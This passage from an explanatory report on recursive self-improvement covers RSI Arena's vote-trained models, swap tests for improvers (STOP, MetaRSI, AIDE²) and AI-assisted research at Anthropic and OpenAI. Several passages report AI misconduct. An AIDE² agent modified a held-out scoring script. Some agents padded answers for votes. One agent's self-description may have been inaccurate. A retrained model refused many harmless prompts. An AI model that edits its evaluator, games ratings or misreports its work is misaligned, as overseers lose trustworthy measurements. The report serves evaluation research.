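| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −207 → −35 | +172 | +4 | 61 → 508 | Imitated preferred answers |
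| Step 5 Preview | −160 → −62 | +98 | +1 | 326 → 322 | Imitated preferred answers |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −92 → −24 | +68 | −18 | 342 → 460 | Did not train on them |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −156 → −96 | +60 | +3 | 269 → 375 | Imitated preferred answers |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −113 → −68 | +45 | +3 | 358 → 382 | Preference pairs |
| Grok 4.7 | −56 → −46 | +10 | −1 | 454 → 401 | Preference pairs |
| GLM-5.3 | −70 → −61 | +9 | −2 | 523 → 414 | Imitated preferred answers |
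| GPT-6 Astra | +1 → +7 | +6 | +11 | 519 → 305 | Rewrote its model's answers |
| Kimi K3 | −112 → −125 | −13 | 0 | 394 → 468 | Preference pairs |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −69 → −83 | −14 | +4 | 335 → 322 | Preference pairs |

Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain was 28 points. The median change in benchmark progress was only 2 points. The two changes were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.19.

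The rating gains are uncertain because they are all measured against NVIDIA Instruct. Judging by the published intervals, the change in that model's rating between the arenas has a standard error of nearly 60 points, and an error in it would shift all ten gains in the same direction. If chance had put NVIDIA Instruct 30 points too high in the first arena, only five of the ten agents would really have improved their models. By a rough calculation, only the DeepSeek-trained model's gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

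An error in this shared reference wouldn't affect the correlation, because it wouldn't change the order of the gains. But with only ten models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The result of −0.19 therefore rules out a very close positive relationship between the two kinds of gain, but not a moderate one.

Even the best benchmark result depends on whether one uses the median or the average. The Astra-trained model's median progress across 12 benchmarks rose from 76% to 87%, mainly because it improved on IFBench, but its average fell from 69.3% to 68.6%. Its scores dropped on MMLU-Pro and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. These drops lowered the average but not the median, because both scores stayed above the median.

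Benchmark scores and votes can also diverge for reasons that have little to do with ability. The MiniMax-trained model's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 48.3% to 4.7%, largely because 1,435 of its 1,584 answers no longer ended with the line that the scoring program reads, which might not matter to a person reading them. In the first stage, the model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 reasoned at great length and solved 66.7% of the problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, while NVIDIA Instruct solved 21.7%. But people rated the Muse Spark-trained model eighth of the ten. The arena hid its reasoning, and when the reasoning used up the whole token limit, as it sometimes did, the model had to give a final answer immediately.

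### What the agents learned from the votes

The DeepSeek-trained model had the lowest rating in the first stage, and it often gave very short answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then trained it on the winning answers from its comparisons, whichever model had written them, along with much other data. The agent also wrote a new system prompt. The model's median answer length grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its adjusted rating almost caught up with NVIDIA Instruct's.

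That rating adjusts for length, so the longer answers were probably also more useful. But the adjustment uses one formula for all models and may not fully correct for answers that become eight times as long.

Some agents deliberately aimed for longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt and training answers to make responses longer. Another chose checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted the votes about as well as length did. But the votes also helped agents find real faults, including incomplete answers, unnecessary refusals and repetition. The Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

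GPT-6 Astra used its 213 comparisons differently, setting 43 aside for testing and using the rest to write 76 corrected answers, some of which fixed errors that the voters may not have noticed. The retrained model gave shorter answers and stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct on the adjusted rating, but on the unadjusted rating it fell from 21 points behind to 93 behind. In an extra round of direct comparisons, NVIDIA Instruct beat it 39 times and lost 18. NVIDIA Instruct is therefore the better choice for people who want the answer they would vote for, even though the two models are level on the adjusted headline rating.

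 Astra's corrections also reflect its own judgment of what a good answer is, since no voter ever chose them.

The second arena used fresh votes, but it is only a partial audit of a loop that learns from votes. If voters in both arenas favour long answers, a model can learn that preference in the first and score higher because of it in the second, just as a bias shared by judge and auditor can inflate a measured gain. The style adjustment corrects for the biases that Huang and colleagues measured, but not for others, such as a liking for confident answers. But an assistant is meant to be useful to people, so their preferences are also part of the goal. A preference is clearly an error only when people would change their minds after checking the answer.

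### Safety without instructions

The StrongREJECT benchmark measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer. After the first stage, the models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, compared with 16.9 for the base model and 1.0 for NVIDIA Instruct. The base model scored low partly because its answers were seldom useful, even though it often didn't refuse. Teaching a model to answer well can therefore make it more dangerous unless it also learns when to refuse.

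In the second stage, the MiniMax-trained model's score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 while its user rating rose by 68 points, so the training would have looked successful from the votes alone. Most visitors had asked for things like analysis, explanations, facts or advice, so the votes probably contained little evidence about harmful requests.

The votes are unlikely to have caused this case, because MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported that it hadn't trained on them. It reported training the model on the model's own answers to public prompts and mathematics problems, keeping those that passed the agent's checks. Selecting for correct mathematics doesn't train a model to refuse, so the model may have lost that ability, but Huang and colleagues don't establish the cause.

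Six models became safer on StrongREJECT, where lower scores are safer, in the second stage, and the other two increases were half a point or less. The DeepSeek-trained model improved from 12.2 to 1.2, even though its new system prompt told it never to refuse a harmless request. However, on BBQ, which tests for social bias, the MiMo-trained model fell from 84.7 to 56.5 because it more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one.

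Step 5 Preview included safety data without being told to, and its model scored a perfect 0.0 in both stages. After the first stage, however, the model refused 22.8% of harmless prompts on another benchmark, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA Instruct. One run per agent is too few to estimate how often this kind of retraining would produce a serious regression, but the MiniMax case shows that one can occur without showing up in the ratings.

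### The votes or the extra time?

Every agent received the user votes together with three more days, so none had the extra time without the votes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the feedback.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash is the closest thing to a control. It apparently didn't train on its votes, but it gained more than did seven of the nine agents that trained on theirs. It is a poor control because it chose its own approach and could still read the comparisons. The evidence that it didn't train on them comes from its own description of the model, and Huang and colleagues found mistakes in some of the other agents' descriptions.

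The late starters' results also suggest that time mattered. MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview had about four days in the first stage instead of six, and their models made the third- and second-largest gains, respectively, in the second stage. MiniMax had also judged time to be its tightest limit. The three models with the lowest first-stage ratings all made large gains too, but they may have had the most obvious faults to fix or been unlucky in the first round of voting.

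A proper test would run each agent with and without the comparisons, starting from the same first-stage model and with the same budget. The comparisons contained real users' questions and rival models' answers as well as votes. Some of those answers came from stronger models, so an agent could improve its model by copying good answers without learning anything from people's preferences. A third run could check for this by keeping the questions and answers but shuffling the votes.

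### Why call it a step towards recursion?

Huang and colleagues argue that recursive self-improvement requires agents that can develop a model from start to finish. All ten agents did this, but on a platform that people ran, and Huang and colleagues don't claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement. They also think users should help define what counts as an improvement, which the second stage let users do. The records and checkpoints let others inspect how each agent reached its decisions.

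These are reasonable grounds for calling it a step. The agents read evidence about their models, chose the changes and trained on them, which is more than the retrained model did in CARE. But the learner and the improver were different models. GPT-6 Astra stayed the same throughout, and none of the Nemotron models the agents trained became an agent. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, repeated optimisation alone doesn't establish recursive improvement.

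The agents' notes and code carried over to the second stage. GLM-5.3, for example, still had the faster training program it had written. So an agent could have become better at post-training even though its weights stayed fixed. A swap test could check this by giving a fresh copy of the same agent the first-stage model and the votes, but not the notes or code.

MASS, one of the self-judging systems mentioned earlier, is an example of a closed loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a single Qwen model design teams of agents, run them, judge the results and train on the records. The trained model then did all of these jobs in the next cycle. After two cycles, performance per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four open-ended benchmarks. MASS has the recursive link that RSI Arena lacks, but its model judges its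 own work, whereas RSI Arena relies on people and outside benchmarks.

The two designs could be combined. Huang and colleagues propose experiments in which the improved models carry out the next round of research. NVIDIA (2026) recommends its released version of the Nemotron model for long-running autonomous agents, so a model of this size might at least be able to attempt the work. It is much less certain whether it could post-train a successor as well as GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that had become more popular with voters wouldn't necessarily be better at post-training.

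## STOP and MetaRSI: testing whether the improver got better

Most of the agents in RSI Arena raised their models' ratings in the second stage, but nobody tested whether the agents had become better at training models. SEAL, A-Evolve-Training and Sage-Evolve each change something that affects later rounds, but none compares its earlier and later improvers from the same starting point. STOP, a program that rewrites its own code, and MetaRSI, which revises how it schedules its own training, both make this comparison.

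### Why a run's history can't settle the question

In most loops, the learner and the improver change together, so gains within a run can't show whether the improver got better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe ECG-RSI, which trains a model to read recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Three successive rounds added 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on outside benchmarks. The gains may have shrunk because the improver got worse, or because fewer fixable errors remained while the improver stayed just as good.

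Comparing only rounds that started from the same score does not solve this, as a small example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng shows. A learner can be in state A or state B, and it scores zero in both. Any improver raises the score by 0.1 from A and by 0.8 from B. The states could be two programs that fail every test, A because it uses the wrong method and B because of one misspelled function name. If a run applies its earlier improver to A and its later one to B, the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 even though the two improvers are equally good.

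The same run is also compatible with a later improver that really is better. The bold numbers below are the only ones the run reveals:

| | Equally good improvers: gain from A | Gain from B | Better later improver: gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | **0.1** | 0.8 | **0.1** | 0.1 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The bold numbers are the same on both sides, so they can't tell anyone which side is true.

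Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove a general version of this. Let g(x, φ) be the gain that an audit would find, on average, after improver φ works on learner x with a fixed budget. A later improver is better from x if

- g(x, φ_later) > g(x, φ_earlier)

Now suppose the state of the learner, together with its history, completely determines which improver the loop has at that point, so that φ = f(x). The run then reveals g(x, f(x)) for each state it visits, but never what a different improver would have done from there. Compare this with an imaginary world in which the choice of improver makes no difference:

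- g̃(x, φ) = g(x, f(x)) for every φ

This world would produce the same data as the real one, so no analysis of the data can show that the improver got better. Statisticians call this non-identification. Adding more rounds or more runs from other starting points doesn't help, because every run still pairs each state with a single improver.

The proof assumes a strict link between learner and improver, but the link can be looser in real loops. If chance sometimes produces two different improvers for the same learner, the data contain a fair comparison. Researchers can also assume a rule for how gains depend on the learner, such as an unchanged improver always closing 20% of the remaining gap, and look for departures from it. Their conclusion is only as reliable as that rule. However, a loop that edits its improver only through its own accumulated changes comes close to the strict case.

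### The swap test

The way out is to apply an improver to a learner that it didn't meet during the run. A swap test does this in five steps:

1. Save an earlier and a later version of the improver.
2. Choose a starting system and make identical copies of it, including its weights, code, data and notes.
3. Let each improver work on its own copy with the same budget.
4. Audit the resulting systems on tasks that neither improver used for any choice, with a grader that doesn't share the loop's errors.
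5. Repeat the comparison, and report the average difference and how much it varies.

In the two-state example, both improvers would gain 0.1 starting from A, or 0.8 starting from B. In the table's other case, the later improver would gain 0.7 more than the earlier one from either state.

The second step is stricter than it looks, since two systems with equal scores can still differ as much as A and B. An improver may also retain parts of an old solution. Hyperagents, a system in which one agent improves another, tested whether its improver transferred to new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't count this as a swap test because the agent that solves the tasks moved with the improver.

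Researchers also have to define "the same budget." Two improvers may each propose ten changes, while one uses five times as much text or training compute per proposal. If the budget counts only proposals, that improver could win because it used more text or compute.

The test is harder to set up when the learner and the improver are the same weights, as in SEAL, but an early and a late checkpoint can each act as the improver for separate copies of a third model. MASS, the self-judging system in which one model designs and runs teams of agents, made a similar comparison between the original model and the next generation. Each designed workflows for the same tasks, and the later model did better.

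### STOP: a program that rewrites its own code

STOP, short for Self-Taught Optimizer, comes from a 2024 paper by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues. Eric Zelikman also led the work on STaR, which changes a model's weights under a fixed procedure. STOP instead changes the procedure and leaves the weights alone.

The improver in STOP is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. A simple version might ask the model for five rewrites of a program, test all five and return the best. Because the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code, and Luo and colleagues note that STOP judges each candidate with executable tests. In symbols, each round is

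- φₜ₊₁ = φₜ(φₜ)

For example, the new improver might prompt the model for more varied rewrites, or reserve some of its model calls for repairing the most promising one. It is better only if it returns better programs, so making its own code shorter or more elegant is not enough.

Selecting improvers by score can favour lucky ones, as the null-loop result showed, so the final comparison needs fresh tasks. In its swap test, STOP ran the original improver and the improver from each later round on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. The main test used 50 unseen cases of learning parity with noise, a problem in which a program has to work out which hidden bits determine an answer, although some of the answers it sees are wrong. STOP repeated the experiment five times and also tried the improver on five other tasks.

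The experiments capped the number of calls to the language model and to the scoring function. Without caps, an improver could get better results just by making more attempts. The caps don't fully equalise compute, because one call can involve much more text than another.

The self-improved program was a better improver than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore classify the result as mixed.

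The GPT-4 result is evidence of improver gain, since the system got better at improving programs while its model stayed the same. But the results with weaker models suggest that this works only when the model is capable enough. Rewriting an improver is probably harder than rewriting an ordinary program, because the effect of an edit appears only indirectly, in the programs the improver later produces. STOP can't raise a weak model to the necessary level because it never trains the model.

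The test compares improvers on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show whether an improved improver is better at improving itself again, as the second of Luo and colleagues' two links requires. Researchers could test this by giving the original improver and its first successor identical copies of the successor's code to rewrite. If the successor produced the better rewrite, its new skill would have helped with the next round of self-improvement. A gain on ordinary programs makes such a result plausible but doesn't establish it, because an improver could get better at puzzles about hidden bits without getting better at redesigning itself.

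### MetaRSI: changing data, harness, weights and schedule

STOP improves a single program. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to everything that goes into post-training. Its system, MetaRSI, treats the learner as a combination of training data, a harness and a model's weights. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills every model role in the loop, including diagnosing failures, proposing changes and deciding what to do next, so a stronger teacher can't account for the gains. MetaRSI scores the model's attempts with test suites and answer keys.

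The system has three levels, each with its own permissions:

| Level | What it may change | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | One changes the training data, one the harness and one the weights | At every step |
| Scheduler and its sub-agents | The order of the operators, and each operator's instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing changes | Between steps |
| Meta agent | The scheduler's own instructions, such as when to stop and how to spend the budget | At the end of a term |

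A term is a complete sequence of steps that ends with the system releasing or rejecting a new version of itself. Tan and colleagues illustrate one with a model that edits files and reports success without checking its work:

1. The data operator sees from the failed attempts that the model knows a check is necessary but doesn't run it. It writes training examples that include the check.
2. The scheduler chooses the harness operator next, because a missing habit is cheap to fix with a reminder. The operator adds two notes and a short procedure to the harness.
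3. The system runs the tasks again. Most of the missing checks are gone, and the remaining failures come from missing knowledge.
4. The data operator builds a new dataset from the latest attempts.
5. The weights operator trains several candidates on it, and a fixed rule releases the best one if it beats the previous best.
6. The harness operator removes the reminders if the model now does the check without them.

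The scheduler can't start training right after a harness change, because the latest dataset still describes the model's behaviour before the change. Training on it could teach behaviour that the system has already improved on. The same rule prevents two training steps without new data in between.

When the term ends, the meta agent reads the whole record. It might find that the scheduler kept starting training runs on too little evidence, and instruct the scheduler to wait for more next time. The swap test examines this change.

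### What MetaRSI can't change

As in Sage-Evolve, the system can't make its own test easier. No level may edit the sealed test questions, the evaluator, the rule for releasing a new version or the record of resources used. The meta agent can change how the scheduler makes decisions, but it can't give the scheduler new powers.

Edits to an operator's instructions go through a further check. The scheduler first declares what will change, and ordinary code then compares the old and new instructions. If the difference doesn't exactly match the declaration, the system rejects the edit. This prevents a sub-agent from making undeclared changes, but it doesn't test whether the declared change is a good idea.

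The meta agent is at the top of the hierarchy. It revises the scheduler, but nothing revises its own instructions. MetaRSI's history changes the component that produces the next improvements, but Luo and colleagues also require the improved improver to help produce its own next improvement. Unlike an improver in STOP, the revised scheduler doesn't write its own successor. Training could improve the model behind the meta agent, but that improvement wouldn't come through the instructions that the meta agent writes.

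### The updated improver adds 7.2 points, the original 4.9

In the main experiment, one term of MetaRSI raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points, from 40.0 to 50.9. The benchmarks cover programming, work in a computer terminal, science questions and competition mathematics. With the same budget, the best single operator gained 6.6 points, and a fixed order chosen by people gained 7.3. These results suggest that the schedule matters, but the experiment compares MetaRSI with other methods rather than with an earlier version of itself.

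For the swap test, Tan and colleagues took one system as the starting point for a second term. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on another, with the same budget. The updated improver added 7.2 points, 2.3 more than the original's 4.9.

The result also shows how a run's history can mislead. The original improver gained 10.9 points in the first term of the main experiment, and the updated one gained only 7.2 in the second. The update still seems to have made the improver better, because the swap test indicates that the original would have gained even less from the same starting point.

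Each number is an average over five independent runs, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng confirm that MetaRSI's developers audited repeated runs of the full loop. With five independent runs on each side, a standard test can distinguish a 2.3-point difference from chance only if the runs on each side have a standard deviation below about 1.6 points. Pairing runs that start from the same system would allow somewhat more variation. Two of the four benchmarks in the main experiment have only 60 and 89 problems, so a few lucky answers can noticeably change a single run's score.

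Tan and colleagues account for the meta agent's work separately from the improvement budget. The test therefore gives both improvers equal resources for the second term, without deducting what the update used from the updated improver's share. This is the right way to find out which improver is better, but whether the update was worth the resources it used depends on how many later terms benefit from it.

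The updated instructions may also contain lessons about these benchmarks, which would help in a second term on the same kind of problem but not in a new field. The same concern applied to A-Evolve-Training's search policy. A swap test on different tasks, with a different learner, would be better evidence of a general skill at improving models.

Tan and colleagues also continued for five terms, once with updates to the scheduler and once without. The total gain was 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without, and the gap widened in every term. But the gain per term fell in both cases. It dropped to about 1.5 points or less in the fourth term without updates and in the fifth with them. The better improver therefore only delayed the slowdown, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion each improvement would have to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder.

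### The Darwin Gödel Machine: evolving and frozen improvers

The five-term comparison compares an evolving improver with a frozen one over a whole run. It is not a swap test, because the two runs soon work on different learners. The best-known example of this design is the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues.

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof of improvement that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires and tests each change instead. It starts with a coding agent that can edit its own code, and it keeps an archive of earlier versions that can serve as starting points for new ones. The same agent solves programming problems and modifies itself, so an edit that makes it better at reading unfamiliar code, for example, could help with both.

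In the control run, the improver, the component that makes the modifications, stays fixed. If the evolving run ends with a better agent, letting the improver change helped. That result is useful for deciding whether to build such a system, but it doesn't establish that a later improver beats an earlier one from the same starting point.

A made-up case shows how the two questions can have different answers. Suppose the earlier improver is good at fixing crashes, and the later one is good at fixing wrong answers:

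| | Points added to a program that keeps crashing | Points added to a program that runs but gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 20 | 2 |
| Later improver | 5 | 15 |

The program starts at 40 points and keeps crashing. In both runs, the earlier improver fixes the crashes and raises the score to 60. The evolving run then switches to the later improver and reaches 75, while the frozen run keeps the earlier one and ends 13 points lower, at 62.

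In a swap test starting from the original program, the earlier improver would win, adding 20 points to the later one's 5. Starting from the 60-point program, the later improver would win, adding 15 points to the earlier one's 2. The improver has adapted to what the program needs, but it hasn't become better in general. Researchers should therefore report which starting systems they use in a swap test, and preferably use several. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest either stating the result for one starting point or averaging over a set chosen in advance.

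In this example, both runs start the second round from the same 60-point program, so that round is also a swap test. From the third round on, they start from different programs. If MetaRSI's swap test is the second term of its five-term runs, about 2.3 of the 5.5 points between the two totals would come from a term that both runs started from the same system. The other 3.2 would mix the effect of better improvers with that of better starting systems.

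An agent's score is also a poor predictor of how well it improves other agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study of self-modifying coding agents in which benchmark scores could diverge from how well the agents' descendants performed. An agent that solves many problems may make edits that don't produce better descendants, while a weaker agent's edits may lead to improvements several generations later. The archive helps because it keeps weaker agents available as starting points.

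A separate weakness of the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores is that they include tasks that guided the search. A related system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, shows how much this can matter. Its accuracy on the 60 tasks used during evolution rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, a gain of 42.4 points. On two held-out sets of programming problems, the same agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, which is still substantial but less than a third of the gain on the search tasks.

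### AIDE²: an inconclusive test

A swap test can also fail to find a difference. Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE², a system that searches for better AI research agents. They tested an agent the search had discovered against one people had designed by having each improve agents from the same starting point, with three runs each. One side ended at 0.780 and the other at 0.782, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

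That is the right description. The scores are almost identical, but with only three runs per agent, the difference would have to exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be convincing by the same test as before. A moderate advantage for either agent could easily have gone unnoticed, so the result doesn't show that the search failed to produce a better improver or that the two are equally good.

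AIDE² also provides a reason for the restrictions in MetaRSI. One of the evolved agents modified a scoring script for held-out tasks. An agent that edits code may also be able to edit the evaluator's code, so a swap test needs an evaluator that neither improver can write to.

### How often researchers test the improver

To find out how common such tests are, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the titles and abstracts on a preprint server for "recursive self-improvement" and its variants. Their 12 queries covered papers submitted by 17 October 2026. The field was growing fast, with 55 of the 173 results appearing in the first 17 days of October, compared with 16 in the first half of the year.

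They excluded surveys, theoretical papers and anything else that didn't run and evaluate an improvement loop, which left 114 studies. Of these, 90 call their own system recursive self-improvement, while the other 24 only mention it as motivation. The results for the 90 are as follows:

| Practice | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the final system on tasks unused for any selection | 54 | 60% |
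| Compares the loop with another use of the same budget | 33 | 37% |
| Audits at least two complete runs of the loop | 20 | 22% |

Most of the studies therefore give evidence about the final system, but few show whether the loop would work a second time. In 66 of the 90, the researchers report only one run or don't say how many they did. Cost is an obvious reason, since one run can involve training many models.

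Among the 90 are 26 that claim a better improver. They support the claim in different ways:

| Comparison | Studies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same start, equal budget | 4 | Is the later improver better from this start? |
| The same, without a stated equal budget | 3 | Is it better, or did it spend more? |
| Evolving and frozen improver over a run | 7 | Does it help to let the improver change? |
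| Something else, such as a comparison with another method | 9 | Does another part of the system help? |
| None | 3 | |

The four matched swap tests come from STOP, MetaRSI, MASS and Sivia, a system that learns to draw. Sivia's initial and learned updaters each revised the same skill, and the learned one did better. The coupled-audit problem could affect the MASS result, because the tasks are open-ended and judges do much of the study's grading.

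The amount of computing required doesn't fully explain why there are only four. Seven of the studies ran a whole second loop with a frozen improver, which may well take more computing than a single round from a shared start. Chen, Zhu and Zheng see the problem mainly as one of experimental design, since repeating a comparison that tests something else won't provide the missing evidence.

Of the 23 studies with any comparison, 22 report that their own method did better, and the other, STOP, had a mixed result. This is weak evidence of how often improvers get better, because researchers whose test ends in a tie have no reason to claim an improvement. AIDE² ran a matched swap test but makes no such claim, so it isn't among the 26.

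### How reliable the count is

An AI assistant did the first round of classification. It read each paper and proposed an answer to every question, along with the passage that supported it. To check its work, a human reader classified a random sample of 30 studies without seeing its answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answer came from whom, sided with the human in 174 cases and with the AI assistant in 3.

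The assistant was therefore wrong on about 19% of the answers. The human's apparent error rate of 0.3% is probably too low, because the third reader looked only at disagreements and so couldn't catch mistakes that both had made.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng used these disagreements to clarify their rules, then had the affected questions answered again for all the studies, with the same kind of AI assistance, before the third reader settled the disagreements. No person individually checked most of the answers for the 85 eligible studies outside the sample. In the checked sample, 45% of the 22 studies that call their own system recursive tested on unused tasks and 14% audited repeated runs, compared with 60% and 22% of all 90. The 60% is therefore probably too high, but audits of repeated runs are rare by either count.

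The count of four swap tests is more reliable. A separate reader, without seeing the earlier answers, examined all 43 works that claimed a better improver or seemed to contain a relevant comparison. This reader agreed with the original classification on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. Of the 16 disagreements over the type of comparison or whether it was a full one, half were only about whether a study stated an equal budget. Including the three swap tests without a stated equal budget would raise the total to seven.

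The search covers only papers on one preprint server that use the phrase, so it would miss a company's unpublished tests or a careful comparison of two improvers described in other terms. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also checked 20 established works, 18 of which the search had missed. These works show a similar pattern, as eight claim a better improver and only STOP has a matched swap test.

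## Anthropic and OpenAI: the loop inside a company

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the improver is the whole research organisation, made up of people and the company's current models. Together they study those models, decide what to change, and train successors. The organisation then uses each successor in its research, so the learner from one round becomes part of the improver in the next. This doesn't happen in RSI Arena or Sage-Evolve.

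An early example is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and described as its first model to be instrumental in creating itself. The team had used early versions to debug the training run, manage the deployment and interpret test results. This connects one version to the next, but debugging a training run is different from deciding what the model should learn.

### Who does what

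Each round of the loop involves reading the evaluations, setting priorities, writing the training code and approving the next model. AI now does much of the coding at both companies, while people still make the main decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, code was the largest category in January 2026. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

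People and models both interpret evaluation results. Agents monitor training runs and analyse experiments, but Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which results to trust. It reports that its model, Claude, can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

Whether this loop is recursive depends on whether the system includes the whole company or only its models. The company reads evidence about its models, chooses changes, keeps them, and uses the new models in the next round. The models alone don't choose the direction. In the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

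The last requirement is that the changed system does its part better. Anthropic tests this in a way that resembles a swap test. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

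Every model starts from the same code, so this comparison avoids the main problem with measuring gains within a single run. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a speedup of real training. A later model could also achieve a larger speedup by trying many more rewrites, unless the budgets match. Still, the test is good evidence that Claude has become better at improving code for one narrow task.

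### Anthropic: merged code and the automation index

Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and other programs generated some of the remaining lines automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

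In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

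In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out broader measures, including how much AI research the models do themselves. The resulting R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj describes the scale's upper levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works without human involvement.

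Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was still done under close human direction, the most common arrangement. None had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

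Anthropic built the index from its own work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. If a newer Claude gave the same work higher ratings, the index would rise even if nobody worked differently. This effect seems unlikely to explain most of the rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could easily explain a few percentage points. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one.

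Anthropic also tested Claude on choosing what to do next, a job that people still do. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models for a better next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session turned out then judged the suggestions. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64%.

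The researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time when the researcher chose badly and 20% when the researcher chose well would win about 42% overall. Claude's judgment has improved, but the test gives no reason to think it now exceeds the researchers'.

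### OpenAI: the research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of model output a day. An agent can run for hours without finding anything useful, so these figures measure adoption better than progress.

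OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. For example, if agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks and half of those successes involved help, they would complete only 30% of the tasks alone.

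*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November claim that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. These results suggest that agents can take over much of the monitoring well before they can build all of the underlying software. The 46% figure and the September figure don't show a trend, because the November one covers shorter tasks and measures something different.

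### Does faster work mean faster progress?

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output, but the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research argues that speeding up research labour 40-fold would do much more than double progress, and guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough to double it. Redwood Research also thinks that measuring the uplift better would be hard but feasible.

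Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, helps to show what they disagree about. If AI speeds up only some of the work, the rest limits the overall pace:

- overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how much faster that work becomes. The remaining time might go to waiting for experiments to finish. The two estimates of what it takes to double progress imply different values of p:

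| Labour speedup needed to double progress | Implied p | Overall speedup if labour is 4 times as fast | Limit if labour takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 51% | 1.6 | 2.05 |
| 5 times | 62.5% | 1.9 | 2.7 |

On this simple reading, a difference of about 11 percentage points in p accounts for the whole disagreement. Even the more sceptical estimate implies that a true fourfold speedup would already have made progress 60% faster. If staff overestimated the speedup and it was really 1.5-fold, progress would be only about 21% to 26% faster, depending on which value of p is used.

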